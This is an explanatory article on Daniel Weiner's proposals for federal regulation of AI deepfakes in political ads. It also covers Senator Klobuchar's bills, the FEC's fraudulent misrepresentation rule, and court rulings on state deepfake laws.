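# Daniel I. Weiner on federal rules for AI in political ads: Congress, the FEC and the FCC

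## How does Daniel Weiner think political deepfakes should be regulated?

A deepfake is a video, image or audio clip of a real or invented person's likeness or voice, made or substantially changed with deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most current AI. U.S. presidential campaigns were already using deepfakes in 2023. By October 2026, Franz and Ridout had tracked $80 million of spending on that year's AI-generated ads (*We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, 2026). Many of the ads did not disclose that they were made with AI, because disclosure requirements vary by state.

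Daniel I. Weiner, a campaign finance and election lawyer, has argued since 2023 for federal rules on political deepfakes. He directs the Elections and Government Program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy think tank and advocacy group at New York University. According to his Brennan Center biography, he was previously senior counsel to Ellen Weintraub, a member of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), including when she chaired it in 2013.

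Congress, the FEC and the FCC could each act on deceptive political ads, but their powers differ greatly. Congress can write new rules for every medium, within the limits of the First Amendment. The FEC administers the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 (FECA), the main federal campaign finance law, and can apply only its existing provisions. For deepfakes, that mostly means a narrow offence called fraudulent misrepresentation, which concerns people who falsely claim to act for a candidate or party. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can require broadcasters, cable systems and satellite providers to disclose information about the ads they carry, but its political ad rules do not extend to social media. In a comment they signed for the Brennan Center (2024), Weiner and two colleagues told the FCC that comprehensive solutions will likely have to come from Congress, and that the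 agency should do what it can in the meantime.

Weiner explains his reasoning most fully in *Regulating AI Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Political Arena*, a paper he wrote with his colleague Lawrence Norden and the Brennan Center published in December 2023. Hasen (2023), an election-law scholar, remarked on his blog the day after it came out that it echoed many recommendations from his own book, *Cheap Speech*. Weiner and Norden added four questions for legislators to work through in order: why regulate, what conduct to cover, how to treat it, and who should have to comply.

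Suppose a Senate candidate buys a television spot in which a cloned voice of her opponent says he will close the state's rural hospitals, which he never said. In 2023, a super PAC (a group that may raise unlimited sums for election spending if it gives none to candidates) did something similar, backing Ron DeSantis for president with a television ad that used a synthetic version of Donald Trump's voice.

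### Why regulate

Lawmakers need to establish first why they are regulating deepfakes, because American law does not let the government ban a lie just for being false, even one with no artistic or other merit. The government has to identify a separate harm and fit the restriction to it. A legislature that is vague about its purpose is therefore likely to lose in court.

Weiner and Norden think two purposes are strong enough to justify regulating political deepfakes. One is keeping the electorate informed. Campaign ads are meant to influence votes, and a convincing fake gives voters false information about their choice, sometimes too late for anyone to correct it. Their example is Slovakia's 2023 election, where fake audio of the politician Michal Šimečka discussing vote-rigging spread in the last days of the campaign. His party narrowly lost, and some commentators speculated that the recordings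 contributed, but the evidence doesn't establish that they did.

To show that this interest has constitutional weight, the two authors quote *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Supreme Court's 1976 campaign finance decision, which calls citizens' ability "to make informed choices among candidates for office" essential. An opponent of regulation can quote that sentence too, because the Court wrote it while explaining why campaign speech deserves the First Amendment's broadest protection. The outcome of the case supports their argument better. The Court struck down FECA's limits on campaign spending but upheld its disclosure rules, partly because disclosure helps voters judge candidates.

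The other strong purpose is protecting the integrity of the electoral process from fakes that mislead people about when, where or how to vote, or that show election fraud that never happened. Weiner and Norden link false fraud claims to violence, including the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Their concern about fake evidence of fraud still looks justified. Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, are sceptical of most deepfake statutes, but they report that election officials now fear fabricated evidence of fraud more than a fake candidate ad. Los Angeles County's registrar had described people using AI to alter real footage of ballot counting in California's June 2026 primary.

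Weiner and Norden are less supportive of two further purposes. Shielding candidates and election workers from abuse is a legitimate aim, but defamation law already covers some of it (two Georgia election workers won a defamation case against Rudy Giuliani), and a blanket rule could chill fair criticism of public figures. Cleaning up political discourse in general is even harder to defend, because the line between disinformation and misguided opinion is often unclear. They do see one advantage in targeting deepfakes, which are false by definition and so give a regulator less room to punish views it dislikes. This argument seems slightly overstated, because a fake recording can carry a true message, as when a cloned voice reads out words its owner really wrote.

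The hospital ad clearly falls under the first purpose. It would fall under the second only if the cloned voice also told people, say, that their polling place had moved.

### What conduct to cover

Weiner and Norden call deepfakes a "threat amplifier". Deceptive ads, voter suppression and attacks on the legitimacy of elections all existed before AI and would continue without it. If that is right, a rule limited to AI would leave much of the problem unaddressed. Their proposed test therefore doesn't refer to any technology. It covers any image, audio clip or video of an event or statement that did not occur, if a reasonable viewer or listener would find it convincing.

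The test thus covers manipulated media generally, including cheapfakes, which are convincing fakes made with simpler tools such as Photoshop or dubbing software. A well-known 2020 video that made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, appear drunk used no AI. Gardner and Cleland, who are on the other side of the debate, see a similar drafting problem. They argue that a liar could avoid a narrow definition of AI by switching to another tool, while a broad definition would cover ordinary photo editing. Dropping the technology from the definition solves this, but the exclusion of ordinary campaign editing then depends almost entirely on the words "did not actually occur."

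Weiner and Norden would not restrict edits that only change someone's appearance or add a synthetic background, because such edits range from harmless to nasty and a restriction would be hard to defend. A drawback is that this would probably exempt the attack ads they mention that darkened Barack Obama's skin.

The test also applies to images of things other than candidates. In 2023 the Republican National Committee ran an ad with AI-generated scenes, including a city under lockdown and a war between China and Taiwan. Weiner and Norden consider this more troubling than trivial uses of AI. It is also a harder case than a cloned voice, because an advertiser can say that the scenes were a forecast and that no reasonable viewer mistook them for news footage.

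They would start with rules for paid campaign ads and borrow a category from existing law, the electioneering communication. This is a paid broadcast, cable or satellite ad that names or shows a federal candidate and is aimed at that candidate's voters within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. They would extend the category to online ads but mostly exclude unpaid posts by ordinary people from the rules.

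Parody and satire are exempt, and so is the press, which may need to show a deepfake to report on it. The hospital ad meets the test, and neither exemption applies to it. A Texas-style statute limited to video would not cover the ad if it ran on the radio, which is why Weiner and Norden insist on covering sound.

### Labels first, some bans

Legislators have mostly chosen between requiring a disclaimer, which is a notice within the ad that its content is manipulated, and prohibiting the ad. Weiner and Norden prefer disclaimers in most cases, mainly for constitutional reasons.

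A court reviewing a ban on political speech normally demands a compelling public interest and a restriction no broader than that interest requires. Courts have usually accepted less for election disclosure rules: a sufficiently important interest and a substantial relation between it and the information that must be disclosed. The standards differ because a ban stops an ad from running, while a disclaimer rule only adds a sentence to it. In *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), which Weiner cites in his FCC comment, the Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules for electioneering communications and observed that disclosure does not "prevent anyone from speaking". The Court treated the two kinds of rule differently in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), striking down a ban on corporations paying for such ads but upholding the disclaimer and disclosure rules for them.

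Weiner and Norden think, by analogy with these cases, that the voter's interest in information "would almost certainly" justify requiring a deepfake label. The prediction is reasonable, but none of the cases was about deepfakes. The disclaimers in them told viewers who had paid for an ad, whereas a deepfake label makes an advertiser admit that part of its own message is artificial, which is more awkward.

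They acknowledge that labels have limits. Some viewers will not notice them, and anyone can edit a label out of a clip and repost it. Watermarks do not fully prevent this. Enforcement is difficult when online ads go to small, targeted audiences with little or no human review. A label can also appear too late to be useful, as in some of the fake Slovak recordings, which disclosed their origin 15 seconds into a 20-second clip.

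Weiner defends bans on deepfakes that have little or no value and do serious harm. The clearest case is fakes that mislead people about how to vote, followed by fake scenes of fraud meant to discredit an election result. Broader bans on election deepfakes "could also be defensible", but probably only if they apply for a limited time before an election, as in Texas (30 days) and Minnesota (90 days), and exempt parody.

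The hospital ad needs at least a disclaimer. But Weiner and Norden also see a "strong case" for prohibiting some deepfakes outright, such as a deepfake of a candidate spread by an opponent. They argue that such material is inherently deceptive and so has less constitutional protection. However, a clearly labelled fake deceives far fewer people, so the argument for a ban is weaker if labels work. If labels mostly fail, a labelling law does little to help voters. Weiner and Norden do not resolve this tension. The Campaign Legal Center (2025), a group that litigates over election law, argued in a brief defending a California statute that the interest in informed voters supports both disclaimers and a ban on fraudulent AI ads.

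Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a real recording can call it fake, and labels do little to prevent this harm. Researchers call the benefit to the politician the liar's dividend. Weiner's FCC comment describes it as especially damaging to elections, which depend on the public believing accurate information. A separate Brennan Center piece, not credited to Weiner, complains that Trump now dismisses any unflattering video as fake.

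Experimental evidence for the liar's dividend is mixed. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested how people respond when a politician falsely dismisses a real scandal as misinformation. According to EGAP's summary, *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, the tactic preserved more support than silence or an apology, including among voters of other parties. But it worked mostly when participants read about the scandal in text, and they found the denial less convincing when they saw video evidence. The video result is reassuring, but it may not last because video has since become much easier to fake. In any case, a disclaimer on the hospital ad would not help authenticate a genuine recording of the same candidate.

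### Who has to comply

Weiner and Norden would focus first on regulating the people who make and spread political deepfakes, especially candidates and political action committees (PACs), groups that raise and spend money to influence elections. Their main work is persuading voters, and courts have long allowed the government to require detailed disclosures from them. Weiner and Norden would also require disclaimers from other buyers of campaign ads. Laws that apply to large numbers of ordinary people sharing political content are the most likely to face a legal challenge.

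Weiner and Norden give platforms a supporting role. They point to the Honest Ads Act, a bipartisan bill that would require large online platforms to keep public records of political ad purchases, and they would also require those records to show whether an ad contains a deepfake. They want platforms to take reasonable steps to ensure that ads carry the required disclaimers. They say only that similar duties "may make sense" for broadcast, cable and satellite companies.

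So in the hospital case, the main duty falls on the candidate who bought the ad, and the television station would have at most a secondary one.

### What changed after the 2024 election

In February 2025 Weiner and four Brennan Center colleagues returned to the subject as part of a much wider programme, *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that the worst predictions had not come true and that it would be "a stretch" to claim AI had transformed the 2024 elections. Campaigns and foreign adversaries had experimented with AI in significant ways, but it did not appear to have radically changed how they operated. Weiner and his colleagues expected heavier use within a few years.

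The 2026 spending figures suggest they were right about the volume of AI ads, but little is known yet about the ads' influence. Brumfiel (2026), in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, found many candidates embracing the technology and no clear sign of whether it would bring out voters. Weiner's disclaimers would not have to rest on proof of influence, just as the familiar "paid for by" notice does not rest on proof that secret funding swings elections. A government that wants to ban an ad needs a more convincing account of the harm, because a ban silences speech.

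The agenda keeps most of the 2023 position. It still puts labels first, treats audio the same as images, covers cheapfakes as well as AI, and focuses on those who pay to influence voters. But it now calls for a label only when manipulation would give a reasonable viewer or listener a "significantly different understanding" of the depicted speech or events from what really happened. Weiner had urged nearly the same wording on the FCC the previous September. The worry is that people will stop reading disclaimers if almost every ad carries one.

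The hospital ad needs a label under either test, but the results may differ if the cloned voice reads aloud a post in which the opponent really did promise to close the hospitals. The 2023 test would arguably still require a label, because he never spoke those words. The 2025 test probably would not, since listeners would get an accurate idea of his position.

The treatment of bans also changed. Panditharatne and colleagues want to prohibit content that misleads people about voting, and they ask lawmakers to consider narrow bans on fake evidence of fraud. A candidate's deepfake of an opponent had earlier been an example of what the law might forbid, but it no longer appears among the examples in their section on political communications. They do not explain the omission, though it is consistent with the legal climate. A federal court had recently blocked a California deepfake law that they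 describe as unduly broad.

That case involved a fake recording of Kamala Harris disparaging her own candidacy, which many people took as satire. The agenda is more tentative about exempting satire than the 2023 paper, which called for clear exemptions for parody in all new rules. The agenda says there "could be a case" for exempting some satire, and acknowledges that a well-drafted exemption might have been right for the Harris video.

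The proposals also expanded to require watermarks in AI-generated content and to oblige later users to keep them intact, which would partly address the problem of stripped labels. They would also require disclaimers on chatbots that campaigns use to converse with voters, and on campaign-run social media accounts that pose as human beings. The 2023 paper did not propose these disclaimers. Unlike a deceptive ad, which is the same for everyone who sees it, a chatbot can adapt its false claims to each voter during a conversation.

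The agenda also focuses less on Washington. It addresses Congress and the states together and expects the states to play a major part, with the new Trump administration's intentions on AI still unclear. In the FCC comment five months earlier, Weiner and his co-signers had welcomed the deepfake laws of nineteen states and the District of Columbia, but said that piecemeal state regulation could not replace consistent federal rules.

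## What would Senator Klobuchar's bills do, and do they meet Weiner's tests?

Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, has sponsored the two federal bills that come closest to Weiner's proposals, but Congress has passed neither. One would ban certain deepfakes of federal candidates, and the other would require a disclaimer on campaign ads made substantially with AI.

Weiner and Norden note in their 2023 paper that the ban exempts parody, but the disclaimer bill did not exist yet. Weiner does not appear to have published a detailed assessment of either bill since, so one has to infer his view of them from his general criteria.

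### The ban on deceptive deepfakes

Klobuchar introduced the *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (S. 2770; U.S. Senate, 2023) in September 2023 with Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins and Democrats Chris Coons and Michael Bennet. The ban would apply to anyone who distributes the forbidden material, including a volunteer who reposts a clip.

The ban covers an image, recording or video that is produced by AI, appears authentic and misleads. It misleads if a reasonable person, considering its quality and where it appeared, would either believe that someone said or did something they did not, or get a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" from it than from the unaltered original. It must also show a federal candidate or be part of a public communication that supports or attacks one.

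Distributing such material is unlawful only if the person does it knowingly and to influence an election or raise money. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the person must know that a clip is fake or only that they are sharing it. A court would probably require them to know it is fake, which would protect anyone who reposts a fake in good faith.

News organisations could show a deepfake if they made clear that it was inaccurate or of doubtful authenticity. Satire and parody would be exempt, even without a label. Candidates would be the main enforcers. They could sue for damages or for a court order to stop the distribution, but they would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases. The FEC could presumably act too, because the ban would become part of FECA. An earlier draft also made every violation automatically defamatory, but the U.S.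 Senate committee handling the bill removed that clause in May 2024.

In the hospital case, the opponent could sue the candidate who bought the ad, and would have a strong claim.

### The disclaimer for AI-made ads

Klobuchar introduced the disclaimer bill in March 2024 with Republican Lisa Murkowski. The U.S. Senate's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 3875, covers political ads in almost any medium, including mailings and phone banks. It applies to ads that openly urge a vote for or against a candidate, ask for campaign money, or merely refer to a candidate between 120 days before the primary and the general election.

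The committee's amended version requires whoever pays for an ad to state clearly in it if generative AI created or materially altered any of its images, audio or video. Advertisers can be sure of complying if they follow a set format. On radio, a spoken statement of at least four seconds names the sponsor and says that it "used artificial intelligence to generate the contents of this communication". A video with sound needs both the spoken statement and text that stays on screen throughout.

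The advertiser's intentions make no difference. Minor edits such as cropping and colour correction are exempt unless they fundamentally change what a reasonable person would understand. Satire is not exempt, and Klobuchar intended that. According to the Congressional Record (2024), she told the Senate that the fake Kamala Harris video Elon Musk had just shared was a parody, so her ban would not cover it. She said it should still carry a disclaimer, because people who heard only a few sentences of it might believe it.

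The FEC would enforce the disclaimer rule with fines of up to $50,000 per ad. An advertiser who didn't answer a complaint in time would be admitting the facts alleged in it. If the FEC did nothing, the person who complained could go to court after 45 days instead of the usual 120. The shorter wait would help, but 45 days is still a long time in a campaign.

The hospital ad would need this disclaimer. But its wording would be the same for a cloned voice as for an AI-generated sunset, so viewers would not learn from it that the opponent never said the words about hospitals.

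### How the bills compare with Weiner's criteria

Both bills cover sound as well as pictures, which Weiner and Norden consider essential. But both are limited to AI, so the Pelosi video would be legal under the ban and would need no label under the disclaimer bill.

The ban also covers much more than paid advertising, whereas Weiner and Norden would mostly leave unpaid posts by ordinary people alone. It can apply to a fake that gives a false impression only of a candidate's "appearance", though they would not restrict purely cosmetic changes. Yet it misses many of the fakes that Weiner thinks the law can most easily forbid. The ban would allow a cloned voice of a county clerk announcing the wrong election day, or an invented video of someone burning ballots, if it had nothing to do with a federal candidate. It would cover the robocall that imitated Joe Biden and discouraged people from voting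 in New Hampshire's 2024 primary, but only because Biden was a candidate.

The ban also lacks the pre-election time limit that Weiner and Norden thought a broad ban would probably need. The heading of the bill's main section includes the words "prior to election", but the operative text sets no period, so the ban would apply year-round.

The disclaimer bill fits Weiner's criteria better. It regulates people who pay for political ads, and it requires them to add information without blocking the ads. By his standards, its main fault is that it would require too many labels. An AI-generated wheat field in a candidate's own biographical ad would probably need one, although it would not mislead voters in the way the 2025 agenda describes.

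The 120-day rule can also apply for a full year. Texas held its 2026 primary on March 3, so the period there would have run from November 3, 2025 until the general election on November 3, 2026. That is far longer than the periods for electioneering communications, the category Weiner and Norden wanted to build on.

The disclaimer bill also has no parody exemption, though Weiner may mind this less now than he would have in 2023.

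Neither bill would make online platforms keep records of the political ads they carry. Weiner looks to another bill for that, the Honest Ads Act, which Klobuchar first introduced in 2017 with Mark Warner and John McCain. It would require large platforms to publish a copy of each political ad, with details of who bought it and its target audience. It would also extend the rules on electioneering communications to paid online ads.

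These duties matter because online ads are easy to miss. A candidate will usually hear about an attack ad on local television, but an online ad can reach a few thousand selected voters and disappear before the person it imitates knows about it. Klobuchar's ban lets candidates sue, but they can't sue over an ad they have never seen, and the FEC can't fine anyone for a missing disclaimer on an ad it can't find.

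### What happened to them in Congress

The Senate Rules Committee, which Klobuchar then chaired, approved both bills on May 15, 2024. The vote on each was 9–2, according to the news report *Senate rules committee ai election safeguards bills*. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, raised free-speech concerns about both, according to Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections*.

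On July 31 Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass both bills by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Majority Leader Schumer (2024) urged senators to agree in a speech that day, *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the damage from a convincing fake is often impossible to undo. Fischer objected to both.

According to the Congressional Record, she objected that the ban was too broad and vague, and would cover ads made with common image and video editing programs. The point about software is overstated, because the ban applies only to material that would mislead a reasonable person. Her objection about vagueness is stronger. The bill prohibits "materially deceptive" media but defines only "deceptive" media, and a campaign lawyer would struggle to say when an impression of someone's appearance becomes "fundamentally different". Weiner could reply that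 a ban limited to invented statements and events would be much clearer, but Klobuchar would have to redraft the bill to limit it that way.

Fischer said the disclaimer bill echoed the Honest Ads Act and the DISCLOSE Act, a bill to reveal more of the donors behind political spending. In her view, both had failed because they placed new federal burdens on free speech. Klobuchar had already argued that the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld disclosure laws, and Weiner's reasoning supports that argument. But it does not fully answer the complaint about burdens, because a four-second statement takes up more than a quarter of a 15-second ad. The format is optional, but few campaigns would risk using another.

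The ban and the disclaimer bill both lapsed when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, the date given in BillTrack50's *S2770*. Klobuchar and the same four co-sponsors reintroduced the ban that March. The U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025), now S. 1213, has the same wording as the version the committee approved in 2024, so it still has no time limit and covers only AI. Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) in September. The Senate bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1213*, and will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

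The disclaimer proposal returned in July 2026 as the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (2026). Its sponsor, Joseph Morelle, and four cosponsors are all Democrats, whereas the 2024 bill had some Republican support from Murkowski. A month earlier, Jeff Merkley and four other Democrats had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026* (2026), which would ban false AI-generated election media and restrict how officials remove names from the voter rolls.

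### Would the courts accept a ban?

Ari Cohn, a First Amendment lawyer, has a more basic objection than Fischer's. At a Rules Committee hearing in September 2023, when he worked for the think tank TechFreedom, he argued that the political deepfakes seen so far had been widely ridiculed and had misled few people. He also said that the First Amendment protects even false speech and that voters should judge what is true in politics. Weiner agrees that falsehood alone cannot justify a ban, but he could reply that voters have trouble judging a candidate when someone has invented the evidence.

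Cohn has since made the argument in court. He wrote FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), in which the two free-speech groups urged the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to uphold a ruling against AB 2839, a California deepfake law.

That ruling is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). The California law prohibited deceptive digital media that was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to falsely undermine confidence in an election result. Anyone who received such material could sue. Judge John Mendez held that the law violated the First Amendment, but his order protects only the three plaintiffs from enforcement: Christopher Kohls, who made the Harris video; the satirical website The Babylon Bee; and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political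 humour.

Mendez agreed with Weiner that political deepfakes threaten the integrity of elections, and he found that California has a compelling interest in regulating them. The law failed because the state had not shown that less restrictive measures would be inadequate. His examples were defamation suits, fact-checking, public education and the crowd-written notes that X attaches to misleading posts.

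Klobuchar's ban avoids some of the defects Mendez found in California's law. California punished fakes that hurt a candidate but allowed flattering ones, which he considered viewpoint discrimination, while the federal ban covers both. It lets only the candidates concerned sue, and it exempts satire outright, whereas California exempted satire only if it carried a label. However, Mendez also objected that California required no proof that a fake had deceived or injured anyone, and the federal ban doesn't require such proof either. It would also face the same question about less restrictive alternatives.

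He suggested several laws that might survive. One would prohibit demonstrably false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, which is also Weiner's clearest case for a ban. Others would cover false speech that actually interferes with voters, or allow suits only by candidates whom unprotected false speech has harmed. The ruling therefore gives some support to Weiner's narrowest proposal, but it counts against his suggestion that a wider ban on candidate deepfakes could be defensible.

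It also creates a problem for labels. Weiner expects courts to judge deepfake disclaimers by the relatively lenient standard they apply to campaign finance disclosure. Mendez instead applied the strictest standard, writing that a mandatory label on parody "would kill the joke". The facts were unusually favourable to the plaintiffs, because they were humorists posting videos online and California's label had to be so large that it would often fill the screen. Klobuchar's disclaimer bill covers only paid ads and allows smaller text. Mendez also criticised California for singling out satire instead of requiring labels on deceptive material generally, which slightly favours a general rule like hers. But he cited an earlier Ninth Circuit decision against a warning that would have occupied 20% of an advertisement, and the four-second statement would take up more than 20% of a 15-second ad.

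A Hawaii law fared no better before the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026). The law made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive election media from February of an election year until the general election. It covered all digital technology, much as Weiner would like, and allowed material that carried a prescribed disclaimer. But it defined an "advertisement" as almost any communication for or against a candidate, paid or unpaid. One plaintiff, Dawn O'Brien, had about 7,500 Facebook followers and wanted to post an unlabeled AI-generated image of Donald Trump endorsing Hawaii's governor. A rule limited to paid ads, which are Weiner's focus, would not cover her post.

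Judge Shanlyn Park held that the law discriminated against speech based on its content and speaker, The Washington Times (2026) reported. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, an article for the conservative think tank American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) welcomed the decision as a victory for satire over an overly broad law.

A Montana case is harder for Weiner to explain away, because it involved a political action committee and a 2025 state law that applied only for the 60 days before an election. Dan Bartel, a former state senator, had sent out campaign material showing three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). He and the committee sued, and their lawyers argued in HLLI's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* that the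 law was vague and forced people to use disclaimers the government had written. Hansen reported in September 2026, in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*, that the judge had ruled for the committee despite the law's time limit.

Minnesota's 90-day ban remains in force, but no court has yet decided whether it is constitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces much of the Eighth Circuit's February decision in a case that Kohls brought with Mary Franson, a state legislator. The judges held that Kohls could not challenge the law over videos he labelled as parody, because a reasonable person would not think they were real. Franson could challenge it because she had shared the Harris video without a label, but the judges refused her a temporary order because she had waited 16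 months to sue. If courts read Klobuchar's ban the same way, it would not cover many deepfakes that carry a clear label, and would work partly as a disclaimer rule.

California, Hawaii and Montana are all in the Ninth Circuit, so the appeal in *Kohls v. Bonta* could affect all three states' laws. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

### State laws or one federal law

Klobuchar told the Senate in July 2024 that 18 states had acted on political deepfakes, but that the country could not rely on a patchwork of state laws and voluntary promises by technology companies. Weiner made much the same argument to the FCC. A single rule would be simpler for national campaigns, which may otherwise need different disclaimers for the same ad in different states.

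Congress, unlike the states, can also amend Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post. Another California law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. Mendez struck it down in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* notes that he did not decide the free-speech arguments. X has made a similar Section 230 claim against Minnesota's law, but the judge rejected it in December 2025 because X had not shown that it was likely to break the state's law, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Neither of Klobuchar's bills would amend Section 230 to settle the matter.

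The First Amendment limits Congress as much as the states, however, and many existing state laws are poor models. Norden surveyed them without Weiner, and most were so broad that they would face tough court challenges, according to NBC News' *States are rapidly adopting laws regulating political deepfakes*. When a court rejects one state's law, other states can learn from the decision and write a better one, but a badly drafted federal law could fail for the whole country.

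## Can the FEC's existing rule against impersonation reach AI ads?

Since Congress has not passed any of these bills, the federal campaign law most likely to apply to a political deepfake is Section 30124 of FECA, which was written half a century ago and prohibits fraudulent misrepresentation. According to Truthout's *FEC faces calls to regulate deceptive AI in campaign ads*, it was inspired by the 1972 presidential election, when operatives for Richard Nixon's campaign published documents falsely attributed to Senator Edmund Muskie, a potential challenger.

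The first of the law's two parts, Section 30124(a), applies only to federal candidates, their employees and agents, and organisations they control. They may not fraudulently present themselves as speaking, writing or acting for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. The FEC takes "damaging" to mean intended to suppress votes for the impersonated candidate or party.

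Section 30124(b) applies to everyone but covers only fundraising. It prohibits falsely claiming to act for a candidate or party in order to solicit contributions, whether or not the claim damages the candidate or party. In a 2010 case, a federal court in Texas found that the founder of a group called the Republican Victory Committee had violated it by raising nearly $50,000 while passing the group off as an official representative of the Republican Party.

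Neither part of the law mentions attributing false statements to an opponent, but the FEC spent more than a year considering whether the law covers it anyway.

### Public Citizen's petition

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, first asked the FEC in May 2023 to say that the law applies to deceptive AI ads. The FEC has six seats and needs four votes to act. Roll Call reported in *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* (2023) that the commissioners split 3–3 on June 22 over whether even to invite public comments. As a result, the petition did not advance.

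In a July 13 letter released by the Office of Senator Luján (2023), a group of lawmakers urged the FEC to reconsider. Public Citizen filed a new petition the same day and said it answered the objections to the first. Public Citizen's co-president, Lisa Gilbert, insisted that the FEC already had the authority it needed, according to Roll Call's *Group pushing FEC on deepfake ads submitting new petition* (2023).

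The new petition asked the FEC to change the regulation that implements section 30124(a). Candidates and their agents would face the law's penalties if they misrepresented an opponent through deliberately false AI-generated content, unless the ad clearly stated that the content was AI-generated and did not show real events. Parody would also be exempt. The proposal was therefore closer to a labelling rule than to a ban, and Weiner also prefers labelling in most cases.

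Public Citizen's legal argument, as the FEC summarised it, was that a deepfake is fraudulent because the candidate never said or did what it shows, and because it aims to deceive the public. That makes the ad deceptive, but section 30124(a) prohibits a particular kind of deception, in which a candidate pretends to speak or act for someone else. The argument succeeds only if making a fake recording of an opponent counts as speaking for him.

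This time the commissioners voted unanimously, on August 10, to invite comments, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC seeks comment on AI petition after earlier deadlock* (2023). The FEC received more than 2,000, many of them supporting the petition, but the Republican National Committee and others argued that section 30124 was never a general ban on false statements in campaigns.

In an October 16 comment supporting the petition, the Brennan Center (2023) urged the FEC to update its rules to cover deliberately deceptive AI content that impersonates candidates in rivals' ads and in third parties' fundraising appeals. It argued that FECA lets the agency address important aspects of the problem, though comprehensive regulation would probably require Congress. The Center's summary of the comment lists no author, so the position is the institution's and not necessarily Weiner's.

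### What the FEC decided

On September 19, 2024, less than seven weeks before the presidential election, the FEC rejected the petition. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), briefly explains that the statute already applies to every means of committing the fraud it describes, so the agency would deal with particular technologies case by case.

Instead, the commissioners adopted an interpretive rule, which states how an agency reads existing law. *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) calls section 30124 "technology neutral" and says a person can commit the fraud with AI, forged signatures, altered documents or any other means. In one respect the rule suits Weiner better than the petition did, because it treats cheapfakes the same as deepfakes.

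But the interpretive rule creates no new duties and doesn't bind anyone, including the FEC. It also leaves the main dispute unresolved. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) notes that the rule does not specify whether a deepfake of a candidate's words or actions is fraudulent misrepresentation. Under the rule, the legal question is whether someone fraudulently claims to be acting for another candidate or party. Public Citizen could argue that using a cloned voice meets that test, and its opponents could disagree.

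This ambiguity probably made the compromise possible. In the 2024 *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard*, the two Democrats praised the compromise as a bipartisan step that provided clarity before the election, and they credited their collaboration with two Republican colleagues, Allen Dickerson and Trey Trainor. But they did not say in it that the law covers invented quotations. They called the rule "a small piece of the puzzle" and hoped Congress would pass the bills the Senate Rules Committee had approved.

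### Cooksey's argument

Sean Cooksey, the Republican who then chaired the FEC, also voted for the decision, but he went much further than the official notice in his *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*. He argued that the agency had no power to adopt the rule Public Citizen wanted, because lying about what an opponent said is different from posing as the opponent. In his view, a false quotation is more like defamation, a matter for state courts.

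He relied on how the FEC handled earlier complaints. In 2014 it considered a website that damaged Sam Aanestad, a rival of the California congressional candidate Doug LaMalfa. It found no violation of section 30124(a), because nothing on the site suggested that Aanestad himself was behind it. In 1993 it reached a similar conclusion about a satirical mailer from the National Republican Congressional Committee. The mailer attributed made-up statements to a candidate but carried a notice identifying its real source.

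The case with the opposite outcome involved the 2000 congressional campaign of Matta Tuchman, a California Republican. Her campaign sent voters a letter that criticised her Democratic opponent and carried the letterhead and return address of the Orange County Democrats. The only sign of its true origin was a notice in very small print on the back flap of the envelope. Four commissioners, including Weiner's future boss Ellen Weintraub, explained in 2004 that the campaign clearly meant to mislead people about who sent it.

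These cases support Cooksey on the central point. In each, the FEC asked whether voters would be misled about the source of the message, and falsity alone was not enough. The statute's wording also supports him, since it refers to a candidate who misrepresents "himself" as acting for another.

Varsha Midha, a law student who helped Harvard's Election Law Clinic draft a comment supporting Public Citizen's petition, told Truthout that a deepfake of Muskie would differ from the stolen stationery only in the technology. Her argument is convincing if Nixon's operatives released the deepfake anonymously, as though it came from Muskie, but less so if they played it in an ad that said Nixon's campaign had paid for it. Viewers of that ad would still be deceived about Muskie's words, but they would know whose ad it was.

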